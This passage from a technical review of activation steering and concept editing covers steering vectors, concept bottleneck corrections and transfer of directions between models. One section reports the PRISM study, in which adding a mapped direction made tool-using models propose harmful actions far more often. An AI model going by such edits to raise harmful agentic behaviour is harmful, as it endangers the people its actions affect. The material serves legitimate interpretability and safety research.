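The lead over prompting is narrower than the lead over older methods. It came from replies that included the concept more strongly, and in the smaller model those replies were noticeably less relevant to the request. The prompting score seems reliable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) tested its own steering prompts on Gemma-2-9B and got 1.079. Prompting did better on some other tasks. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of formatting instructions when they were in the prompt and at most 71.9% when Heyman and Vandeputte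 steered it, partly because a single direction can't express a detail such as the number of sections.

Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction trained for its effect may work through a dormant part of the network. Matching the activations a prompt produces should make this less likely, because the model reaches those activations without any edit. In a test of steering Llama-3.2-3B towards sycophancy, the edited activations from layer 10 onwards were closer to the prompt's than those from a reworded version of that prompt were.

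Davarmanesh and colleagues improved steering by collecting better data for the direction. They start with prompts that have a prefix, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage, and prompts that don't. At each layer, they read the activation at the token that attended most to the prefix, instead of at the same token every time. In Llama-3.1-8B, this change alone raised the success rate on the 512 concepts from 49.3% to 78.2%.

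They also changed the labels. Every prompt with a prefix originally had a label of 1, but a prefix about fear of snakes affects the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?" They therefore replaced the 1 with the amount of attention the chosen token gave the prefix, which raised success above 90%. These results don't come from AxBench, so the percentages can't be used to rank the method against Heyman and Vandeputte's. But choosing the token automatically removes much of the trial and error that a fixed location was supposed to avoid.

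Nobody can rank Steerling-8B's built-in embeddings against these methods from the published scores either, because Guide Labs used a different model and judge and did not score how well replies followed an instruction.

### Correcting concepts in an ordinary classifier

The most direct comparison of networks with and without labelled concept units comes from image classifiers and artificial data. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a way to correct concepts in an ordinary network, as people do in a bottleneck model. Split the network at a layer, so that *h* turns the input *x* into an activation *z*, and *g* turns *z* into the answer. The correction has three steps:

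1. Train a probe *q* to predict the concepts from *z*, using a small set of labelled examples.
2. When a person supplies the concept values *c′*, search for a new activation *z′* that minimises λ*L*(*q*(*z′*), *c′*) + *d*(*z*, *z′*). The first term is small when the probe reads the corrected values from *z′*, and the second is the distance from the original activation.
3. Give *z′* to *g* and take its new answer.

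With a linear probe and one concept, moving *z* perpendicular to the probe's direction would add distance without changing the probe's output. The edit therefore steers along a direction found after training, with a strength that depends on the input and the correction.

Laguna and colleagues call the benefit of such corrections intervenability. It is the average of

(loss before the correction) − (loss after the correction)

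over examples and choices of which concepts to correct. If a correction lowers the loss on one X-ray from 0.9 to 0.4, that X-ray contributes 0.5. A negative average means that true information about the concepts makes the predictions worse.

They also used this measure to fine-tune the network. In the version they tested, they trained only *g*, the layers that read the concepts, to lower the loss on corrected activations. The probe and the first part of the network stayed fixed, so every concept was represented exactly where it had been before.

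*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* compares the ordinary network, the fine-tuned network and a bottleneck model on four datasets.

| Data | Ordinary network | After fine-tuning | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, concepts determine the answer | Corrections helped a little | About as good as the bottleneck | Corrections helped much more |
| Artificial, some relevant concepts missing | More accurate than the bottleneck | Corrections helped more, and accuracy stayed ahead | Least accurate of the three |
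| Animal photographs | Corrections helped | Better than the bottleneck | Corrections helped a lot |
| Chest X-rays | Corrections did not help | Better than the bottleneck | Worse than the fine-tuned network |

The first row favours trained grouping, because corrections worked much better with concepts built into the network than with a probe added afterwards. But the artificial data had exactly the structure that a bottleneck model assumes. On chest X-rays, a more realistic case, the fine-tuned network did best even before any corrections, with an AUROC of 0.808 against 0.789 for the ordinary network and 0.765 for the bottleneck.

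On the X-rays, the probe read the concepts from the ordinary network about as well as the bottleneck model predicted them, with AUROCs of 0.743 and 0.744. Corrections still didn't help the ordinary network. Laguna and colleagues suggest that its predictions may not have relied much on the concepts, and the similar AUROCs make it unlikely that the concepts were missing or hard to find. Fine-tuning *g* made corrections work without moving any concept, which suggests that an edit's success depends more on whether the later layers use a concept than on whether its place was chosen in advance.

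Another of their comparisons supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned the whole network to predict the concepts as well as the answer, which should make the concepts easier to read. On the artificial data, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.716 to 0.784. Yet corrections improved the predictions less than in the network without fine-tuning.

The comparison was not entirely fair to bottleneck models. Laguna and colleagues trained theirs jointly, and Koh and colleagues had found that jointly trained models respond less well to corrections than independently trained ones. The fine-tuned network was also trained with corrections, while the bottleneck model was not, although it could have been, using RandInt or a similar method. Intervenability measures how much an edit improves the answer, so an edit to one concept could change several others and still score well.

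### Steerability over the course of training

Language models become easier to steer as ordinary training goes on. She, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked this in *Linear Steerability in Language Models*, using copies of CrystalCoder, a model with about 7 billion parameters, saved throughout its training. They lightly fine-tuned each copy on dialogues, estimated directions for six emotions from pairs of short scenarios, and added each direction to the activations at ten layers. ChatGPT then rated how strongly the replies expressed the emotion.

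Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training. The model could write angrily when prompted well before steering could make it do so. Steering therefore required more than the ability to express anger.

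That something may be a clear direction for the concept. She and colleagues measured how closely activations from new scenarios lined up with each estimated direction. Before 48% of training was complete, the scores for anger looked like noise, but after 68% they exceeded 0.8 in the upper layers. Similarly, steering towards correct answers on multiple-choice tests lowered accuracy in copies of the model saved early in training and raised it in later ones.

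This is what we would expect if separating a concept from others makes it editable. The emotions also became steerable at different times, which counts against the simplest alternative, that the model just got better at everything. If general improvement alone were responsible, anger and sadness should have become steerable at about the same time.

The correlation doesn't prove that separation causes steerability. Part of it comes from the method, which used the same vector to measure separation and to steer the model. If the estimate of that vector was noisy, both the measurement and the steering would fail, even if the copy had a usable direction that a better method could have found. Davarmanesh and colleagues showed how easily a poor estimate can make a concept look impossible to steer.

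Training also changes many things at once. As a model trains on more angry text, it may separate anger more clearly and, independently, come to use anger more in predicting the next word. Perhaps only the second change matters for steering. In Laguna and colleagues' networks, extra training made concepts easier to read without making corrections work better. Testing whether separation improves steering would require increasing the separation of one concept at a fixed point in training and leaving everything else the same. Trained grouping is one way to do that, but She and colleagues examined only models with ordinary training.

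### The missing experiment

The decisive test would compare the best edits of the same language model with and without grouping. For example, researchers could take one partly trained model and continue its training in three ways:

| Version | Extra training | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The text alone | How well people can edit the concept with no help from training |
| Grouped | The text, plus a method that puts the concept in a chosen place | Whether grouping helps |
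| Practised | The text, with edits along a post hoc direction switched on at times | Whether learning to respond to edits is enough |

The third version matters because some forms of trained grouping, such as Ye and Cui's flags, also train the later layers to respond. If the grouped model beat the ordinary one but not the practised one, the benefit would come from the practice rather than the location.

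Every version should have the same labelled examples, which can also be used to find post hoc directions. The researchers would choose each edit's layer and strength on one set of prompts and test it on another. They would then compare the versions' selectivity and perplexity when the edits affect the target equally, and their perplexity without any edit. Training each version several times would show whether the differences are larger than expected by chance.

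The experiments on Phi-3-Mini's flags, the California dimension and Steerling did not include a comparison with a direction found after training. Roland and colleagues came closer by testing GRAM against add-ons to a frozen model. GRAM did better when labels were missing or several add-ons were active, so those are promising conditions for comparing trained grouping with directions found after training.

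The experiment should also test removing a concept. AxBench and the 512-concept test score edits on whether they make a model express a concept, and post hoc methods have become good at that. Neither test measures whether an edit can stop a model from using a concept without affecting related ones, and trained grouping might be more useful for that.

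## Do edits still work on new inputs and tasks?

People fit an edit to a limited set of examples, but they usually want to use it on other inputs. Suppose someone uses short stories to find or train a direction for dogs. The edit could then generalise in three ways:

- To new examples of the same task, such as other short stories.
- To shifted inputs, such as stories full of spelling mistakes, or stories written under a new system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model). For an image classifier, the shift might be blur or noise.
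- To a different task that uses the same concept, such as translating a text about dogs.

Most tests cover only new examples of the same task. For shifted inputs, the evidence on trained grouping comes mainly from image classifiers, while the evidence on post hoc directions comes from language models. Tests of transfer between tasks mostly use post hoc directions.

### Correcting concepts in noisy images

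In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues studied trained grouping. They added random specks to up to 10% of each test image, then corrected the concepts in several kinds of classifier with labelled concepts.

In a plain bottleneck model, noise matters less with each correction. A correction sets a concept to the same value however noisy the image is, so once a person has corrected every concept, the later layers receive the same input as they would for a clean image. Accuracy on noisy and clean images was the same by then.

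Concept embedding models did much worse on noisy images than on clean ones, even after every concept was corrected. These models compute the vectors *c*⁺ and *c*⁻ from the image, and a correction only chooses between them. Suppose *c*⁺ for "striped wings" is (1, 0.3) in a clean photograph, where the second number carries extra information about the species, and noise changes it to (1, 5). A person who can still see the stripes sets the probability to 1, and the later layers receive (1, 5), although the second number never exceeded 1 in training. They may then predict the wrong species even though the concept is right.

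Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. They also found it in other models that let information bypass the labelled concepts. The problem would not have shown up in tests on ordinary photographs, because leaky models respond well to corrections there.

Their remedy, MixCEM, reduces the extra information when the network is unsure of a concept. Each concept has two fixed vectors, *c̄*⁺ and *c̄*⁻, which are the same for every image. The network adds an image-specific part *r*, scaled by its uncertainty *H*:

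*c*⁺ = *c̄*⁺ + (1 − *H*)*r*⁺

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the predicted probability of the concept, and *c*⁻ has the same form. *H* is 0 when the network is certain and 1 when *p* = 0.5. This works because noise makes the predictions less certain. In the example, the fixed vector might be (1, 0) and the image-specific part (0, 5). If *p* = 0.6, *H* is about 0.97, and the later layers receive roughly (1, 0.15). For the clean photograph, with *p* = 0.99, they receive (1, 0.28), close to the original.

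MixCEM also trains its later layers to work without the extra, image-specific information. Training randomly drops that information and adds a loss for answers based only on the fixed vectors and the true concepts. Corrections still worked well when the researchers kept this loss but removed the one that trains the network to predict the concepts. As in Laguna and colleagues' classifiers, how well corrections worked depended heavily on what the later layers had learned to use.

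The table shows accuracy on clean bird photographs before any corrections. The bottleneck models here are jointly trained.

| Model | All 112 attributes | A quarter of them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck | 71.0% | 56.5% |
| Concept embedding | 76.7% | 74.4% |
| MixCEM | 76.5% | 74.5% |

On this task, MixCEM lost almost no accuracy on clean images, and it kept the advantage of leaky models when many attributes had no labels. On other datasets, its accuracy was up to about two percentage points lower than that of concept embedding models.

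The researchers' minimum standard for noisy images was that, after a person corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as a predictor that receives those concepts and never sees the image. MixCEM was the only leaky model that usually met this standard, failing only on two datasets with unreliable concept labels. Its largest improvement over concept embedding models was about 48%, on animal photographs with labels for a tenth of the concepts. MixCEM also responded better to corrections under blur, lower resolution and other shifts.

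The remedy makes corrections work on noisy images, but it doesn't make the network robust to noise. With a quarter of the bird attributes and noise in 5% of the pixels, MixCEM's accuracy before corrections fell from 74.5% to 29.7%, while concept embedding models scored 24.1% on the noisy images. Corrections did not always bring MixCEM back to its accuracy on clean images. The corrections also came from the dataset's labels, which noise can't affect. A person would have to recognise the concept in the noisy image, and couldn't reliably correct a concept such as stripes if the noise hid it.

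Language models might have the same problem. Clamping the dog flag in Phi-3-Mini sets 4 of 3,072 numbers to fixed values, and an unusual prompt could push the others outside the range that the later layers can handle. Ye and Cui did not test this.

### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

Early work on steering language models with post hoc directions mostly reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual prompts. They tested two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about traits a model might express. For each set, they computed a difference in means from 40% of the questions and tested it on a separate 50%.

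Researchers added a steering vector *v*, multiplied by λ between −1.5 and 1.5, to one layer's activation at the last token. They then measured the margin, which is the model's score for the answer that expressed the trait minus its score for the other answer. Steerability is the slope of this margin as λ rises. If the margin for one question is −1, 1 and 3 at λ = −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 2 and steering works. If the margin for another question is 2, 1.5 and 1 at the same values of λ, the slope is −0.5, and steering towards the trait makes the model less likely to express it.

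Every trait had a wide spread of slopes, including some negative ones. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. An average can hide this. If half the questions have a slope of 2 and the other half −1, the average is 0.5, which looks like a weak success. These results are for new examples of the same task, and generalising to those is the easiest kind of generalisation.

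Some of the spread came from how the answers were presented. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the target answer was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No" where those were the options, so the vector should have favoured neither. But steering worked better towards B in a dataset about corrigibility (accepting changes to one's goals), and better towards A in one about self-awareness. "Yes" was usually easier to steer towards than "No". Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter would not remove these differences, because the correction shifts the margin by the same amount at every λ and doesn't change the slope. These cues explained much of the spread in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

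They then tested vectors computed under the ordinary prompt in cases where the system prompt or the user's message told the model to show or avoid the trait. Traits that were easy to steer under the ordinary prompt tended to stay easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, though, steering worked less well under the new prompts.

Steering vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompts if the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. This correlation was weak, but it suggests a practical problem, since people mostly want to steer a model towards things it does not already do.

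These results are partly out of date, because both models are old and the edit used a plain difference in means at a single layer and token. Heyman and Vandeputte's trained directions have since achieved much higher average scores. But average scores don't show how many inputs an edit pushes the wrong way, so we can't tell from them whether newer methods have solved the problem.

### Predicting which directions will be reliable

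A follow-up from February 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, identifies two properties of the activations that predict whether steering will work. One is separability, or how clearly the activations for a behaviour and its opposite form two clusters. The other is directional agreement, which is calculated by taking the difference between the two activations for each example, then averaging the cosine similarity between each difference and the mean difference.

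Two sets of examples can give the same steering vector but have very different agreement. The differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.98 with it. The differences (3, 0) and (−1, 0) also average to (1, 0), but their cosines with it are 1 and −1, so the agreement is zero. In the second set, adding *v* moves one example opposite to its own difference, so steering could plausibly backfire there.

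Both properties take little effort to measure before running an edit, but they, like the separation that She and colleagues measured, may not be what makes steering work.

Sparse Concept Anchoring could help test whether directional agreement makes steering reliable, because its penalty trains for something close to that agreement. If agreement does cause reliability, steering should backfire on fewer prompts in an anchored language model than in an ordinary one. Concept Concentration reduced jailbreaks, including kinds outside its training data, which is the best evidence so far on unfamiliar prompts from a language model trained for easier editing. Grouping may make an edit affect concepts it was not meant to, as when the dimension reserved for "California" also came to represent Texas and Japan.

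### From recognising an object to drawing it

*Where a New Concept Must Enter* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between tasks in unified multimodal models, which can both interpret and draw images. The main model, BAGEL, has 28 layers. Some of its weights are used for both tasks, and others only for drawing.

The researchers created 56 objects from 3D models and gave each a made-up name, such as "brindolt", that meant nothing to BAGEL. They then tried to make BAGEL draw a named object by using only the activations it produces when it looks at pictures of that object. Their activation edit needs no training:

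1. Show BAGEL pictures of the object and average its activations at one layer. Call the result *a*.
2. Run text containing the name and average the activations at the name's tokens in the same layer. Call this *h*.
3. Do the same for the other objects in a group of eight. Let *ā* and *h̄* be the group averages of *a* and *h*.
4. Calculate a new activation for the name: *h′* = *h̄* + |*h* − *h̄*| (*a* − *ā*) / |*a* − *ā*|, where the bars around a vector stand for its length.
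5. Whenever the name appears in a drawing prompt, add *h′* − *h* to the activations at its tokens.

The formula turns the part of *h* that distinguishes this name from the others until it points the same way as the part of *a* that distinguishes this object. For example, let *h̄* = (5, 5), *h* = (5, 7) and *a* − *ā* = (3, 4). The distinctive part of *h* is *h* − *h̄* = (0, 2), which has length 2. Turning it to point along (3, 4) gives 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), so *h′* is (6.2, 6.6) and the edit adds (1.2, −0.4) to *h*. Replacing *h* with *a* would also bring in every general difference between picture and word activations, and Qiu and colleagues note that such an edit is large enough to destabilise the model.

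This is a post hoc edit. The weight edit it was compared with trains a small set of added weights until *h* − *h̄* points the same way as *a* − *ā* at a chosen layer. That resembles anchoring, but the target location comes from the model rather than the trainer, and nobody then edited the concept there.

A drawing counted as correct if an image-recognition model matched it to the right one of 24 objects. Guessing would give 4.2%, and the unedited model scored 3.9%.

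| Layer | Activation edit | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52.8% | 60.2% |
| 7 | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 36.6% | 80.0% |
| 14 | 4.0% | 80.8% |
| 21 | 3.3% | 35.2% |
| 27 | 3.9% | 11.5% |

The activation edit worked in the early layers but had no effect from layer 14 onwards. The weight edit worked best around the middle of the model, and its effect faded more slowly. One possible reason is that a loss at layer 14 can also train the layers before it, so the concept may already be in the activations of earlier layers.

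A control edit gave each name the direction of a different object, at the same strength. The model then drew the wrong object and its score fell to zero, so not every disturbance of that size helps.

BAGEL could use the new concept to recognize pictures as well as draw them. With the activation edit at layer 7, it picked the right name for a picture from a list of four 90% of the time. But when it had to come up with the name itself, it got the first piece of the name right 12.5% of the time, the same as guessing among eight names. The activation edit could hardly have done better, because it takes effect only once the name is in the text. The weight edit doesn't have this limitation, but it scored 9.4%, probably because its training taught BAGEL what the name refers to but not when to write it.

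Ordinary training on one task left a similar gap. After BAGEL learned to caption pictures of the objects, it could also draw them 36% of the time. After it learned to draw them, it could pick their names from a list more often than before, but it was no better than the original model at producing the names itself.

Transfer also depended on which part of the network stored the concept. When captioning training changed only the attention weights that both tasks share, BAGEL matched names to pictures 98.4% of the time but drew the right object only 7.8% of the time. When it changed only the shared MLP weights, the figures were 99.1% and 33.9%. Testing only the trained task would have shown almost no difference between the two. Likewise, in trained grouping, a concept can sit in its reserved place and work well on one task but be of little use on another.

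Aligning activations does not guarantee transfer. In one captioning experiment, researchers trained the activations for names to match those for their pictures perfectly after the last layer, but the drawing score fell from 56.2% to 49.2%. A penalty that anchors a concept may therefore have to align activations at the right depth.

The activation edit also worked in a second model, Janus-Pro, but not in two others, Lumina-DiMOO and Omni-Diffusion. In those two, the edit could still change what the model drew if it gave the made-up name the activations of a real word such as "elephant", so the procedure itself was working. Qiu and colleagues note that BAGEL and Janus-Pro interpret pictures with encoders that represent what the picture shows, while the other two use codes designed to rebuild its pixels. They conclude that both tasks have to represent concepts in a common form. But the four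 models differ in many other ways, and they say that confirming their conclusion would require training one architecture with each kind of encoder.

As a side effect, the weight edit at layer 14 lowered BAGEL's score on 553 ordinary drawing prompts by 0.1%. Training it in the usual way to draw the objects lowered the score by 41%. The activation edit could not affect these prompts because none of them contained a made-up name.

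### Swapping one concept for another

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) tested whether a post hoc direction still works in a setting unlike the one it came from. To find a direction for "black hole", they asked a language model to remember that concept, then gave it the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." They averaged the activations over that sentence and subtracted the activations it produces regardless of the concept.

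They used these directions on prompts that require an unstated concept. In one prompt, the model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. It must work out that the object is a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". Each prompt had a partner with the same relation but a different unstated concept. In an invented example of a partner, the model would have to name the boundary around the planets that orbit the Sun, where the concept is the solar system and the answer is "heliopause".

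The edit removes the original concept's component from the activations and adds the partner concept's direction. If the model uses the concept to find the answer, it should give the partner's answer to the original question. The table shows the lowest and highest results among five models, with 2,400 trials on each. A swap is clean if the partner's answer is among the model's ten most likely next tokens and the original answer is not. The first three rows use one of two methods that Gong and colleagues tried for carrying a direction from one layer to another.

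| Edit | Partner's answer in top ten | Original answer in top ten | Clean swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and add | 31–61% | 4–30% | 19–59% |
| Add only | 23–58% | 9–48% | 9–55% |
| Remove only | 4–5% | 30–43% | 1–2% |
| Add a random direction | 2–5% | 90–97% | 1–2% |

The directions came from a sentence about Paris but also affected answers to questions about other subjects, which is good evidence that they carry over between contexts. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect. Removing the concept eliminated the original answer in more than half of the trials, but Gong and colleagues did not report whether the edit also harmed unrelated answers.

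The swaps are weaker evidence of transfer between tasks. Both prompts in a pair use the same relation, and the task is always sentence completion. The researchers also set the strength of the added direction by measuring it on the partner prompt, which someone applying the edit to a new task would not have. A top-ten ranking is also a lenient standard, since the model may still rank nine other tokens higher.

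Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on a grouped concept in a language model. Ye and Cui come closest, with a handful of replies in which the same flags changed both a story and an answer about a favourite animal. A proper test would clamp the dog flag while the model translates, summarises and classifies texts, and report success rates for each task. Sometimes an edit should affect only one task, and Fraser plans to test this with his colour equations.

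## Do edits carry over to other models and larger ones?

People who can edit one model often want the same control over others, such as its next version or a larger one. They can repeat the whole method by training the new model in the same way and editing it at the chosen place, or they can transfer the edit itself by taking a direction from one trained model and using it in another. Most research on transferring edits uses post hoc directions.

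### Translating a direction

Suppose that model A represents dogs on its first axis and outdoor settings on its second, while model B does the reverse. A text about a dog in a park gives (0.8, 0.6) in A and (0.6, 0.8) in B. A's dog direction is (1, 0), but suppressing that direction in B gives (0, 0.8), which removes the outdoor setting and leaves the dog. Models of different sizes can't share a direction's coordinates when their activations have different numbers of dimensions, such as 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B.

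To translate a direction, researchers run both models on the same texts, record the pairs of activations, and fit a mapping

*h*_B ≈ *M* *h*_A + *b*,

where *M* is a matrix and *b* is a fixed offset. In the example, *M* swaps the two numbers and *b* is zero, so *M* turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), which is B's dog direction. The texts don't have to be about dogs. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) fits its mappings on neutral text without concept labels. A direction then transfers only to the extent that both models represent the concept along directions that the mapping matches up.

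A steering direction is a difference between activations, so the offset cancels and *v* becomes *Mv*. The same paper explains that a probe needs a different rule. If a probe scores A's activations by *w·h*_A, using it in B requires translating B's activations back with a reverse mapping *N*. Without the offset, the score is *w·*(*N* *h*_B), which equals (*N*ᵀ*w*)*·h*_B, so the translated probe is *N*ᵀ*w*.

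The two rules can give quite different vectors. Suppose B stores the first number at twice the size, so *M* doubles it and *N* halves it. The direction (0.6, 0.8) then becomes (1.2, 0.8) for steering but (0.3, 0.8) for reading the concept. The rules agree if the mapping is a pure rotation. Suppression measures a concept and then subtracts it, so transferring suppression to B accurately requires both rules.

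### From a small model to a large one

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma-2-9B with directions from Gemma-2-2B. They fitted the mapping on ten million tokens of general text, adding chat data for the versions trained to follow instructions, and matched layers at a similar relative depth. Their formula adds the offset *b* to each mapped direction, which is hard to justify because the offset shifts every direction the same way.

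The mapped directions could make the larger model write about dogs, write in French or write in capital letters. For these three behaviours, mapping the latents of a sparse autoencoder worked better than mapping activations. Bello and colleagues also report that a mapped direction that controls refusals had the same effect as the larger model's own direction, based on curves averaged over 15 replies at each strength.

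They also used the multiple-choice questions from Tan and colleagues' study of unreliable steering. On most sets of questions, the margins produced by the mapped direction correlated strongly with those produced by the larger model's own direction. But a high correlation is weak evidence here. If the unsteered margins for three questions are −1, 1 and 3, and the model's own direction raises them to 1, 3 and 5, then a mapped direction that does nothing still gives a perfect correlation. They also report a low squared error, which is better evidence as long as the steering was strong enough to change the answers.

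Another of their results may be no better than chance. They found that the decoder directions of two sparse autoencoders, one for each Gemma model, were close to linearly related. The linear fit's total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) was about 114, far below the error for random matrices. But if each of the 16,384 directions has length 1, as is usual, fitting them with 3,584 unrelated variables would leave an error of √(16,384 − 3,584), or about 113. The random matrices may have given a larger error only because their entries were larger.

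Oozeer and colleagues studied the same problem independently in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). Bello and colleagues write that, unlike them, Oozeer and colleagues mainly used a non-linear autoencoder as the mapping, trained it on the same data used to find the directions, and got mixed or negative results with linear mappings like those above. A mapping trained on that data might work only for the concepts in it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) guards against this by fitting a rotation on some concepts and testing it on others that share no word stems with them.

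Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried larger models and more pairs. They looked for a direction related to harmful actions that a model proposes when it can use software tools. They fitted the mapping only on harmless inputs and dropped the offset. The table shows how many percentage points each edit added to the share of replies proposing a harmful action. Each test used 800 replies.

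| Models | Mapped direction, added | Larger model's own direction, added | Mapped direction, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 | – |
| Ministral-3, 8B to 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 | −7.7 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B to 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 | −35.2 |

The mapped direction did far better than the larger model's own in Qwen and worse in the other two. The researchers chose the strengths separately, and for Llama the model's own direction was twice as strong. The larger Qwen model very rarely made harmful proposals, with only four in the data used to choose its layer, so its own direction may have been a poor estimate. If so, borrowing a direction from another model was useful here.

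Random directions changed the rates by at most 1.6 points in the larger models. But Bonás and colleagues also tried directions computed with shuffled labels, which should contain no information about harm. In the larger Llama model, adding one of these raised harmful proposals by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 points for the mapped direction, so the mapped direction's effect is poor evidence that the mapping preserved its meaning. The measured benefit of subtracting the mapped direction from that model ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points, depending on which language model judged the replies. Performance on legitimate tool use fell by at most 2.8 points in any test.

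Most other results also put mapped directions close to a model's own, with some gaps:

- In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), directions mapped by a rotation scored 5.6 points lower on average than directions found in the model itself.
- *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used mapped directions to make a model reply in a chosen language. This worked well for some languages and not others, and tended to work better for common ones. Results for formatting instructions were weaker.
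- *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal of all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Mapped directions had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for each model's own, but the difference was not statistically significant. A baseline scored 65.7%, so this measure barely separates the methods.

Using a mapping to transfer an edit still requires access to the second model. Bonás and colleagues needed the larger model's activations to fit the mapping, and they had to observe its behaviour to choose the edit's strength. Bello and colleagues tested only models from one family with the same tokenizer, and they consider transfer between families an open problem.

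### Choosing the location in advance

If two models both represent dogs on their first axis, the concept can be found in each without a mapping between them. Suppressing the first dimension is also well defined in a model of any width. Fraser and Wielopolski's autoencoders come close to testing this idea, although that was not their purpose. Red ended up on the first dimension in all 60 of their networks, and suppressing that dimension was selective across them with no mapping.

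Those networks shared an architecture, training data and a labelling rule. A harder test would anchor a concept in two language models of different sizes and apply the same edit to both without adjustment. Even if the concept had the same location in both models, the edit might need a different strength in each, because each model's later layers learn separately how to respond to activations at that location.

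The sign of the edit could change too. Steering towards California required a negative number, but another training run with the same gradient-routing mask might need a positive one. Anchoring avoids this problem by choosing the direction as well as the dimension. Ye and Cui's flags also fix the values that mean "on" and "off".

A concept layer also avoids the need for a mapping between models. Guide Labs used the same library of labelled concepts for models of every size, but each model learned its own embedding for each concept. An editor can therefore use the same instruction for every model, such as "add the embedding for English football", and apply it with that model's own embedding.

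All of these approaches require control over how both models are trained, whereas a mapping can connect two models that others have already trained, if their activations are accessible.

### What happens as models grow

In the technical report on Steerling-8B, Guide Labs asks whether its concept layer still works as models get larger. The company trained models with and without the layer at several sizes, fitted trends to four measures of interpretability, and used the trends for the diffusion models to predict Steerling's scores. All four measures improved with more training compute.

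| Measure | Better when | Predicted for Steerling | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts | Lower | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Share of each prediction that comes from concepts | Higher | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Match between concepts' names and the words they favour, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The overlap was smaller than predicted, but the last two scores were slightly worse than predicted. The trends are also noisy, explaining between 50% and 73% of the variation among the smaller models. Steerling's scores were measured after mid-training, which added a penalty on overlap and switched off the residual more often, so they don't isolate the effect of size.

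Guide Labs says the study covers three orders of magnitude of compute, but most of that range is the gap between the small models and Steerling. The small models with a concept layer used between about 10¹⁹ and 3.1 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a 31-fold range, and Steerling used 7.6 × 10²².

None of the four measures tests whether edits work. The match between names and words comes closest, because steering adds a concept's embedding, and an embedding that favours the right words should make those words more likely. But Steerling scored 3.73 on this measure at the end of pretraining, and in a steering test on a late checkpoint, about a third of concepts never became active at any strength. The company published steering scores only for the 8-billion-parameter model, so there is no trend in steering to extrapolate. In GRAM, however, switching off a module separated topics more clearly in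 larger models.

The study gives better evidence about how much the concept layer raises loss. Models with the layer had a slightly higher loss than ordinary models trained with the same compute, and the gap did not grow over the range tested. Guide Labs acknowledges that this comparison is biased. The layer accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling, which handicaps the smallest models and makes the larger ones seem to improve faster. Steerling's loss was 2.72, compared with a prediction of 2.61, so its perplexity was about 12% higher than predicted.

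For each kind of trained grouping, the next table lists the largest network in which researchers have edited activations. The autoencoder's size is calculated from the number of units in its layers.

| Method | Network | Parameters | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept anchoring | Colour autoencoder | About 400 | Suppressing red |
| Gradient routing to one dimension | Model with a California dimension | 303 million | Adding to the dimension |
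| Reserved flags | Phi-3-Mini | 3.8 billion | Clamping the flags |
| Switchable modules | GRAM | 5 billion | Switching off a module |
| Concept layer | Steerling-8B | About 8 billion | Adding an embedding |

The quality of the evidence varies, but not in order of model size. The autoencoder has the most thorough measurements, while the evidence for the flags in Phi-3-Mini consists of a few sample replies. Researchers have tried post hoc directions in larger models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Bonás and colleagues used.

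### Flying robots

Activation edits can also change how a robot moves. In *Latent Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) reduced collisions between small drones and their surroundings by editing activations in the network that controls each drone. The network was not trained to group concepts, but its design keeps some information apart by using separate encoders for the drone's own motion, its neighbours and nearby obstacles. The encoders' outputs together form an activation of 30 numbers.

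The edit makes the network respond as if a crash were closer than it is:

1. A classifier checks whether the current activation resembles those that came before collisions in earlier flights.
2. If it does, a second small network predicts what the activation would be ten steps later on the way to a crash.
3. The predicted numbers for neighbours and obstacles replace the current ones, and the drone turns away sooner.

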